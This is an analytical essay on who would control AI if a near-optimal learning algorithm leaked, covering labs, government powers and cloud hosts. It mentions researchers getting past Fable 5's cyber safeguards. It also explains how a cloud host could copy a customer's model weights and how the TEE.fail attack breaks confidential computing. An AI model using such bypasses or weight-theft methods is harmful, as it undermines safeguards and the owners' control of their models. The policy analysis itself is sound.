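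AI may make it easier to steal model weights. In an internal OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, Infobae reports. But no model broke into a fully protected target, and none solved the 15 hardest challenges. Well-protected weights would probably still be hard to steal, at least with an AI of this level.

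In the scenario, stolen weights would also go out of date. A thief would get everything the system had learned up to the day of the theft, while the lab's copies would keep learning. If the lab ran ten times as many copies as the thief and could combine what they learned, the stolen version might soon be far behind. But a thief who had more chips could overtake the lab.

Sometimes nobody has to steal a leading model, because a competitor gives away one that is nearly as good. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading models by about three months in data up to October 2025, and by about four months since January 2026. A few strong releases could reverse this small increase.

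If the same lag applied to the scenario, anyone with enough chips could run something as good as the lab's original system within about four months. By the end of the first year, such a system would have been available for about eight months. But the estimate comes from a period when several companies had reasons to give their weights away. Meta earned its money from advertising and had started late, and Korinek and Vipra argue that open release was the only way for its first Llama model to matter in the market. A company with a working near-optimal learning algorithm would have much more to lose by publishing its weights.

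### Whether a lead grows or runs out

The post claims that the labs would "have made themselves irrelevant by developing an optimal algorithm and leaking it". This depends heavily on the algorithm being optimal. If there were a lot left to improve, the leading lab could use its better AI to do the research and extend its lead.

Korinek and Vipra describe what they call an intelligence feedback loop, in which a lab with better internal models writes better code and finishes its next model sooner. They think the leading lab could keep extending its lead, provided that progress does not become harder too quickly. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help, and the first lab to have such a model ends up with a monopoly.

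Suppose two labs have equal resources, one is four months behind the other, and each lab's progress depends only on how capable its own AI already is. The follower then reaches every stage four months after the leader, for as long as the process lasts. But how much more capable the leader's AI is depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubles once a year, the leader's AI is about 1.26 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every four months, the leader's is twice as capable, and if it doubles every month, sixteen times. So if progress speeds up, the leader's advantage can grow rapidly even while a lag of the kind Epoch measures stays constant.

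In practice, labs have unequal resources. A leader that earns more can buy more chips, which lengthens its rivals' lag, while rivals shorten the lag by distilling the leader's models and recruiting its staff.

The most direct evidence on the feedback loop comes from labs' reports about their own work. Anthropic says that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The company also looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress and did not find one.

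These two findings are more compatible than they may seem. Suppose Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before. The work would then take 74% of the original time, so the lab would move only about 1.35 times as fast. To double its pace this way, the lab would have to hand over half of the work and have it done instantly. The calculation is crude because it treats research as a series of fixed-length tasks, while cheap AI labour also lets a lab try things it would otherwise have skipped. Still, it suggests that the loop could stay weak for some time and then strengthen quickly as the human share shrank.

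OpenAI's classifications also suggest faster improvement. OpenAI judged that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement, which measures how much a model can help make AI systems better. GPT-6.2 Astra, released later the same year, is the first model at that level that OpenAI has sold to the public. Rivals can now buy access to a model that OpenAI considers useful for AI research. A lab that wanted its lead to compound would have reason to keep such models in-house.

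In the scenario, by contrast, the loop would soon run out of design improvements. If the best possible version is three times as efficient as the leaked one, a lab that finds it first has a threefold advantage until the others find it too. If they take a year or more, the advantage could still be decisive after one year. It would almost certainly be gone after ten, so the post is roughly right on the narrow question of design.

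The lab would have other ways to stay ahead. Its copies would have more experience, and it could use its early profits to buy chips before prices rose. How long its lead in experience lasted would depend on how quickly the value of further experience fell. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that firms that are behind can have the advantage if the returns to extra data fall fast enough. A medical AI probably learns less from its thousandth hospital than from its tenth, and a follower's AI that had learned from fifty hospitals might be close enough to the leader's for most patients. Chips wear out and become obsolete, but a lab that was first in line for new ones could turn a lead of a few months into one that lasted years.

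### Concentration in the market for models

If several labs stayed about equal, none of them could control most deployments. Korinek and Vipra examine whether that balance is likely to last, starting with costs. Training a model is expensive, adapting it to a new use is much cheaper, and running it is cheaper still. If a model costs $1 billion to train and one cent per answer to run, a lab that sells a billion answers must charge $1.01 each to cover its costs, while a lab that sells a hundred billion can charge two cents. The largest seller can therefore undercut the others, and because one model serves many industries, it can spread the training cost over its sales in all of them.

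The cost of entry has also risen steeply. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for the leading systems has grown about threefold a year. If the market grows more slowly, it can support fewer and fewer labs. They compare this to the early days of digital platforms, when many companies lost money for years until one or a few survivors could charge what they liked. Users' reluctance to switch helps the leader in both markets. But AI models lack one of the platforms' advantages, since a person who uses ChatGPT gains little when somebody else joins.

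Writing in November 2024, Korinek and Vipra saw a highly competitive market. A year earlier, their first draft had described GPT-4 as having a clear technical lead. Now the top models were so close that, in blind comparisons by users, OpenAI's best would beat Google's only about 55% of the time. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

Two years later, the competition is still intense. OpenAI set the price of GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below that of GPT-6 Astra and says the new model beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on legal tasks at a sixth of the cost. PYMNTS reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon has the top scores on tests of legal and tax work and costs less than half as much as the most advanced models. Yet the best models have become more expensive to use. OpenAI charged the equivalent of $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output from GPT-4o in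 2024, and it now charges $40 for the same amount from GPT-6.2 Astra. This shows that customers will pay more for the best model when cheaper ones are available, but it doesn't prove that labs have gained market power, because the newer model does far more with each token.

There are some signs of the shake-out that Korinek and Vipra feared. xAI, which ranked third in their table, is now part of SpaceX and rents computing power to Anthropic, which ranked fourth. SpaceX still seems to be in the race to build the best models. It has bought Cursor and released new versions of Grok since May, when *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) suggested that Musk's company might be giving up. The survivors have also become much larger. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, and Bloomberg reports that it is now raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

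The scenario would change the cost structure on which the theory is based. Without a long training run to pay for, a small company could start with a few chips and improve from there. The largest operator might still have an advantage, because it could gather experience from more customers and spread the cost of gathering it over more sales. Whether one lab came to dominate the market would then depend on whether customers let it pool what its copies learned in their offices, which a bank, for example, might well refuse to do.

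Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could weaken the feedback loop by making labs share research results and by giving outsiders quick access to the best tools. Regulators might then deliberately cause something like the hypothetical leak in the post. Dangerous methods would spread too, as Korinek and Vipra acknowledge.

### Labs on the five criteria

Labs are better placed than the other groups to recognize a breakthrough, but even experts can misjudge which of many ideas will matter, as Google's surprise at the rise of language models shows.

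They also move quickly. OpenAI updated GPT-4 seven times in under 20 months. After holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, it was selling a replacement less than two months later, despite pausing training of its most capable systems. According to Bloomberg, it resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. Pauses like this are a sensible response to accidents, but after a leak they would give time to competitors who did not pause.

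A lab can use as much AI as it can get for research on better AI. Today it also has to sell much of its output to pay for its chips, and the buyers choose the tasks. To direct most of the copies of its AI itself, a lab would need another source of income and would have to settle any disagreement among its leaders and staff about what the copies should do.

Labs' control is weaker because they can be replaced, and a leak would make replacing them easier. Cursor had a substitute for OpenAI's models within hours. Hannover Messe's *Two News Items, One Lesson on Control* (2026) describes how companies that had built their work around Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 lost it overnight when US export controls forced the model offline for nineteen days in June 2026. Such companies do depend on a lab in the short run, but the episode also shows that a lab can be easy to coerce.

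AI labs have money, staff and weights, but most run much of their AI on machines they don't own. Google DeepMind is an exception, since its parent company owns data centres and designs its own chips. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic could not keep up with demand for Claude and had to limit customers' use. It loosened the limits as soon as it had a deal to use Colossus, a data centre belonging to SpaceX, whose owner had called Anthropic "evil" less than three months before. Clubic, citing TechCrunch, puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month.

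A lab in this position could keep the algorithm secret and still be vulnerable. The owner of the data center it rents could see how much the lab was earning without understanding the method, and could raise the price or use the capacity for its own models when the contract ended. If the algorithm leaked, the owner could also run it. If SpaceX then decided to use Colossus for Grok instead, Anthropic would still have its weights, but it would have to find somewhere else to run them while chips were in high demand.

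## Governments: law, procurement and force

A government can stop a lab's AI without owning any chips, as the United States showed when it forced Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. Choosing what the AI does is harder, because the government needs either the lab's cooperation or enough legal power to overrule it. Government powers range from making requests about when a model goes on sale to seizing a company.

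### Rules on release

The US government relies mostly on persuasion to influence new AI models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026). It gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to devise a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026). Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or permit (Alston & Bird, 2026).

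Although the system was voluntary, OpenAI soon complied when two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the US government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. On 26 June, OpenAI gave access to around 20 organisations (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The administration then dropped its objections, and OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports.

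Accounts differ on who chose the first customers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* says that OpenAI shared the details of its vetted partners with the authorities, while Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that the government had to clear each customer first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, evidently agreed with the second account, since he said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". For 13 days, officials had a large say in who could instruct the model, but the approved customers still chose the tasks, and the government refused uses without directing any. OpenAI had the legal right to say no to the government, though it had just seen another lab lose its best models to a binding order.

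The European Union has formal power over AI models, whereas Washington's power is informal. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a lab barred from the EU market could keep running the same model elsewhere. An American order can reach further because most of the leading labs, with their staff and weights, are in the United States.

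The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one of the weaker forms of government control. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it doesn't forbid or require any use of AI, though an auditor's report could give officials earlier warning of a breakthrough.

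### The June export order

Export controls are binding, and a single letter can put them into effect. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners for defensive work. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and Mythos has fewer. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls on a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to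 Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

The order came after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the technique made a cyber weapon workable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's account, in which the researchers got Fable to find a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published no evidence against it.

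Commerce relied on an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security, it has used these letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. It is much less clear whether they can cover the use of an AI model. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights or code, and the department has long classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the government's best reply is that a foreign lab could copy the model's abilities through distillation. The essay finds this weak because the rules do not count handing over a finished program as releasing its source code, even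 though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program.

Rozenshtein is more willing to accept the government's authority, at least over the weights and particular dangerous answers, but he doubts that it covers all remote use. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. He reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. If so, a lab could not have predicted from a model's abilities alone whether it would receive such a letter.

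The dispute ended in a bargain. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of US organisations. The letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, listed them in an annex and allowed their foreign employees to use the model too. Four days later the government lifted the controls, and Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised government testers earlier access to its models, as well as staff and computing power, apparently to avoid further delays, according to Fortune (2026).

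Officials in this case refused a use of Fable and assigned it no tasks. Their refusal stopped the model for nineteen days and also led Anthropic to change what every customer's copy would agree to do, including copies that no foreigner ever used. A government that can cut off a lab's income can therefore influence the AI's behaviour without needing access to the weights, provided the lab wants its income back more than it objects to the change.

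The order worked because only Anthropic held the weights of its models. After a leak like the one the LessWrong post imagines, the Commerce Department would have to write to everyone with enough chips, many of them abroad. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls work only on physical things that can be tracked, such as goods with serial numbers. Chips can be tracked this way but ideas can't, which is largely why US attempts to restrict the spread of strong encryption failed in the 1990s.

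### The Pentagon as a customer

The Pentagon is a very large customer, so it can set conditions. It came into conflict with Anthropic because the company would not allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February 2026 Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their defence work.

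Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with opposite results. In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. On 25 September, in a case about a different rule, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) treats that decision as a victory for Trump, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

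Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. The judges in the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to stop it doing work that the department considered authorised and necessary. They accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives made no difference. By this reasoning, a lab's ability to change the weights is a risk to a customer who depends on the model. An army that took this risk seriously would demand its own copy of the weights, on its own machines, where the lab could not change them. It would then control the deployment, in the sense used here.

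The Pentagon tried to direct certain uses of Anthropic's models, and when the lab refused, the Pentagon stopped buying. The threat of lost sales was evidently not enough to make the lab agree. In July, five months after the designation, Fortune put Anthropic's value on the private market at roughly $1 trillion. A military buyer does better when several labs offer similar models, because it can buy from one that accepts its terms. If only one lab had the scenario's algorithm and would not sell it for war, the Pentagon would have to give up or compel the lab to provide it.

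### Compulsory orders and secrecy

The US government's main legal tool for compelling companies is the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept a defence contract and fill it before its other orders, and lets him allocate materials and services for national defence. The act also allows the government to demand information from industry. President Biden used this power in 2023 to make labs report on their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the requirement in January 2025. Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it every few years.

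In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the Pentagon had threatened to invoke the act to make the company remove its safeguards. He pointed out that this contradicted its other threat, since the Pentagon was calling Claude both essential to national security and a danger to it. With such an order, the government would have gone from refusing uses of AI to directing one.

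It is unclear whether a court would have upheld it. The act plainly covers an order to supply lorries to the army before supplying a supermarket. Making a lab retrain a model into a product it has never sold goes further. A court might see that as an ordinary contract with unusual specifications, or as something Congress never authorised.

Secrecy orders could matter more before the method leaks than afterwards. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency finds that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Thousands of such orders are in force. The inventors of the scenario's algorithm could avoid the act for a while by not applying for a patent. The Atomic Energy Act goes further, because it makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment somebody thinks of it.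 Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but would have to do so before the method spread. A secrecy order stops the lab from selling the method, but doesn't require it to run any copies for the government.

Chinese officials have less need for emergency laws. Companies must file public chatbots with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment before launch, and a 2017 law obliges organisations to assist the intelligence services. The state can also gain a board seat, as it did in 2021 when a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. These arrangements let officials request particular uses of AI as well as forbid them, whereas European law mostly provides for prohibitions. Outsiders can't easily judge how often Beijing has told an AI company what its models should do, since neither side has much reason to publish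 such requests.

### Seizure and the steel mills

A government's strongest option is to seize a company or its machines. An American president who tried this without Congress would face a precedent from 1952. That April, with a steel strike about to interrupt the supply of weapons for the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government and follow his instructions. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No law had authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided not to. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

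Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in that case has become the usual guide to presidential power. He thought a president had the most power when Congress had authorised his actions and the least when he acted against its will. The ruling therefore limits presidents who act alone. It would not stop Congress from passing a law to take over AI labs with compensation, and in a serious crisis Congress could do so within days.

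The case also suggests how a seizure might work. Sawyer did not need to know how to make steel, because the managers stayed. A government that took over a lab would similarly depend on its researchers, and if they resigned, it might be able to run the model but not improve it. Resignations would matter less with the scenario's algorithm, which improves through use and leaves little for researchers to redesign.

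How quickly courts act also matters. They took 55 days to undo Truman's seizure of the steel mills, and he had nothing to keep afterwards. Officials who seized an AI lab could copy its model weights in an afternoon, long before a court ruled. A judge could order them to delete the copies, but the lab would have no good way to check that they had done so.

### The argument over nationalisation

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would eventually run the development of superintelligence through something like the Manhattan Project. He expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028. He reasoned that once officials understood that AI could decide wars, they would no longer leave its development to start-ups that foreign spies could easily steal from.

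This has some historical support, since states took charge of nuclear weapons as soon as they saw what the weapons could do. But nuclear weapons are unusual. Armies also need electricity, steel, explosives and computers to fight, and governments mostly buy these from private firms. Governments keep the last steps secret, such as the plans for a particular bomber, and leave the rest of the industry open. If AI is a general input like electricity, an army could rent the same model as everyone else and protect only its own data and instructions.

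People who expect a government takeover of the labs reply that electricity never had a step that a state could deny to its enemies. Advanced AI might have one, because it needs very large numbers of chips, and a rival that could not build a comparable data centre might still steal the finished weights. That gives a government a reason to guard the lab as closely as it guards enriched uranium. The disagreement is over which step is hard. If it is obtaining the weights or the method, the state has to control the lab to keep its advantage, but not if it is adapting a widely available model to war.

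In the leaked-method scenario, governments would have much less reason to run a secret project, because there would be no method left to protect. The experience of particular copies would still be worth protecting. An AI that had spent a year planning naval operations would have learned things that no rival's copy had learned, and the navy could classify its weights without owning the company that sold it the original. The leak would also reduce what a government gained by taking over a lab. Suppose the lab that invented the algorithm ran 10% of the world's AI chips, while data centres on American soil held 60%. Nationalising the lab would give Washington a tenth of the deployments at most. It would have to take over the data centres to direct a majority.

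Governments also have many options short of nationalisation. A few officials could visit each leading lab, ask to follow its progress informally, and mention the laws that might otherwise apply. Something close to this happened in June 2026. Informal supervision takes few resources and can expand quickly, but it depends on officials understanding the significance of what they see. An AI that convinced them of the stakes might appear only when many others were about to build the same thing, too late for exclusive control.

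Nationalisation would leave fewer organisations running very powerful AI, and so fewer chances for a reckless release or for one of their leaders to order an attack. A state can also wait when a company with investors often can't. But a single national project would put enormous power in the hands of whoever ran the government, including officials who might use it for a coup. Rival states would probably treat the project as a threat and speed up their own. The argument for having fewer organisations is strongest when only one or two countries can build the system, since nationalising a lab in California does nothing about the ones in Beijing. The concern about concentrated power applies however many countries can build it, because a government could use the AI against its own citizens whatever other countries did.

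### What happened in the war games

Researchers have simulated this contest in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which teams play national governments, such as those of the United States and China, and technology companies, such as Google and Baidu, racing to build "radically transformative" AI. It began in 2018 as free-form role-play and gained fixed rules in 2019. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. An independent expert questioned the three lead facilitators in a structured way about the patterns they had seen.

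In these games the power to steer AI was very unequal, partly because the best models needed so much computing. The facilitators concluded that states and the public are constantly catching up with the effects of the last generation of AI, unless they regulate the pace of progress or invest in foresight. Governments usually reacted late, and American elections disrupted long-term plans. The teams represented only governments and companies, so the games provide little evidence about what the public could do.

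Governments still strongly influenced how the games turned out. Companies tended to side with their home states, with American firms in one bloc and Chinese firms in the other. When players cooperated on safety, it was usually because a government had imposed it, through nationalisation in China or a public-private partnership in the United States. The side losing the race often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI, so a lab's lead could be worth little if a hostile state was willing to destroy its data centres.

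Two other patterns in the games fit the leaked-method scenario. Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events, and several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time.

All this is evidence about how informed people expect governments and companies to behave. The designers chose which moves were possible and how fast AI improved, and the facilitators who reported the patterns had also overseen the games. Players would steal models if the rules made it easy. Governments' late reactions in the games deserve more weight, because the June executive order came after AI had already become good at finding software flaws. The US government did act faster than the games would suggest in one case, forcing Fable offline within three days of its release.

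### How governments could lose the power to refuse

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how a government that waits too long could lose the ability to stop AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He starts from a plan in which states ban training runs above a certain size, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would make the ban easier to evade, and inspect one another.

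Barnett then identifies fifteen ways states could lose this option and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He considers four reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and a refusal by some states to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places that nobody tracks. He calls the remaining five almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, new and more efficient kinds of AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of AI that acts autonomously.

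Better algorithms make a ban harder to enforce because they reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by between 3 and 60 times a year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, at the slow rate it would take about 33,000 after one year and fewer than two after ten. At the fast rate it would take under 1,700 after one year and less than one after three. Progress would probably hit a limit well before that point. But even the slow rate, if it lasted, would mean that inspectors had to search people's homes rather than a few dozen data centres.

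The scenario's algorithm would break the plan in another way. Barnett's regime relies on training being far easier to restrict than use, since training a model may take tens of thousands of chips and running it only a few. He acknowledges that future AI might blur the distinction between training and running, and a system that learned as it ran would remove it. Inspectors would have to monitor chips constantly, because a small, harmless copy could become dangerous by learning as it worked.

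The scenario's assumption that more chips always give more intelligence would help governments, however. The most capable copies would need the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find. A government might fail to stop thousands of less capable copies and still prevent anyone else from running a highly capable one. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power now sits in relatively few large data centres, and that tracking new chips at the factories would be easier than finding chips already sold.

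Governments could also weaken their own position. Barnett warns that a state expecting a ban might stockpile chips or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, which would give its rivals reason to do the same. His paper is most persuasive about the order in which options disappear, and less persuasive about whether governments would agree to the plan while they still could. The plan would require the United States and China to accept a degree of mutual inspection that neither has accepted for AI.

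The powers that Barnett hopes to preserve are all powers to refuse permission. A state with perfect monitoring could prevent a dangerous deployment anywhere on its territory, but the owners of permitted deployments would still decide what those systems did. However, the inspectors would have an up-to-date list of every large cluster in the country, which would be very useful to a government that later decided to take over the clusters.

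### Governments on the five criteria

Governments have become more aware of what AI systems can do, but they still depend on companies for help. In June the US government learned of the weakness in Fable from a company's report, and it needed OpenAI's engineers nearby while it tested GPT-5.6. CAISI and the agencies named in the executive order give the US government a better chance of spotting a breakthrough than most governments have. But they mainly look for dangerous cyber abilities, and a system with a new learning algorithm might look unremarkable on such a test until it had been learning for some time.

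Governments can stop an AI deployment faster than they can start one. A letter stopped Fable within hours, but to build a military AI system, officials have to find money, choose a supplier, satisfy security rules and persuade their own staff to use the result. A year after the invention, a government would probably be much better at preventing deployments than at running its own, unless it had taken over an organisation that was already running them. Within ten years, it could build almost anything its legislature would fund.

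Governments could use AI for many purposes, including tax collection, policing, health care, intelligence and war, and they don't need to sell the results. But a democratic government's purposes can change at an election, and its agencies often disagree. For example, the US government treated Anthropic as a danger to its army and as a partner in testing models in the same year.

The most powerful governments can tax, borrow and put pressure on suppliers such as Nvidia, but companies own most of the machines the AI would run on. A government can rent that capacity in peacetime and might commandeer it in an emergency. Smaller states could do neither on a large scale, because most of the data centres are in other countries.

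Governments' greatest strength is that they are hard to replace. A lab can look for another cloud provider, but it cannot easily find another state, because its staff, offices and data centres are all within reach of the police. No other candidate can lawfully use force against the rest. A government cannot, however, give orders to the copies that run in other countries. Each of the main candidates answers to at least one government, but they do not all answer to the same one, and the leaked method would be available in every country that had chips.

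## Platform companies: data centres and access to users

If the method leaked, five American companies would own most of the chips that could run it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. (A hyperscaler is a company that runs data centres on a very large scale.) Companies with data centres can run copies of an AI themselves. Many platform companies also have access to users through phones, search engines, office software or messaging apps, which lets them influence whose copies people try first. Oracle has data centres but few consumers, while Apple has sold phones to a large part of the world and owns comparatively little AI hardware.

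### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI measures computing power in "H100 equivalents", which compare each chip's top speed with that of the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022. The world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Google is the largest owner, with around 25% of all the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Epoch AI estimates these figures from company disclosures, analysts' research and press reports, and leaves out chips smuggled into China. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the five companies' combined share is so far above half that they probably own a majority.

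The company that owns a chip is not always the one that decides what runs on it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each leading lab used in December 2025, regardless of who owned the chips. The central estimates are 1.7 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceX's. Together, the five labs used about 40% of a total of 15 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use.

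Google and Meta use some of the remaining AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see, which is probably very lucrative, and the cloud companies rent others to thousands of smaller customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists renting, in-house labs and in-house products as the three main uses of the hyperscalers' chips, but the researchers can't tell which is the largest. So nobody outside these companies knows what share of the world's AI they direct today.

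The labs would find it hard to buy enough machines to stop renting. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, whereas OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, much of it on rent. The top labs may use a much larger share of the world's chips within a few years. If they are still renting by then, they will depend more on the owners.

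### What a host can do to a customer's model

A cloud company could switch off a model on its machines, inspect it, copy it, or run it for its own purposes. Switching it off is the easiest, because the host can close the customer's account or cut the power without understanding the model. Encryption doesn't prevent a shutdown, since an encrypted computer still needs electricity. The customer's only protections are its contract and the courts.

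To inspect or copy the model, the host has to read the weights. A careful customer encrypts them on disk and keeps the key. But chips can't compute on encrypted weights at a useful speed, so the customer has to decrypt them in the machine's memory to run the model. On an ordinary rented server, the host operates the software that divides the machine among its customers, and this software can usually read all of the memory. A host willing to break its promises could therefore save the decrypted weights and run copies on its own chips with its own instructions. It would control those copies completely, and the customer might never find out.

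Newer processors offer a defence called confidential computing. The chip encrypts its working memory with keys that the host's software can't reach, and it sends the customer a signed proof of which program is running. The customer releases the key to the model's weights only after checking the proof. This makes it much harder for the host to copy the weights, but the host still has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 placed between the processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys used to sign the proofs, which would let an attacker fake a proof for a machine that protected nothing. Chip makers generally don't promise that these defences will stop physical attacks. Data centres have guards to keep such devices out,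 but the guards work for the host and so don't protect the customer from it.

Often the lab has already given the host its model to sell. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer their cloud customers models from several labs and run the copies themselves. Amazon says that its service, Bedrock, runs the models in accounts the labs can't enter, which keeps customers' requests private from the labs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a lab may have no operational control over the chips in such arrangements and so can't move them to its own research. The main things stopping the host from changing the instructions or keeping the weights for itself are the contract and the number of engineers who would have to keep quiet about it.

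In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian and two partner publications had reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of enormous numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's investigation found evidence for parts of the report. Microsoft said it had looked only at its own business records, such as emails and accounts, because it had promised not to read customers' data. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft controlled only its own services, so it couldn't stop the unit from taking the work to another provider.

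### Contracts between labs and clouds

A contract is often all that separates hosting an AI from controlling it. Anthropic's contracts became public when it prepared to sell shares in the autumn of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic must pay at least $114.5 billion to Google by 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even for machines that it leaves idle. These contracts mostly cannot be cancelled unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

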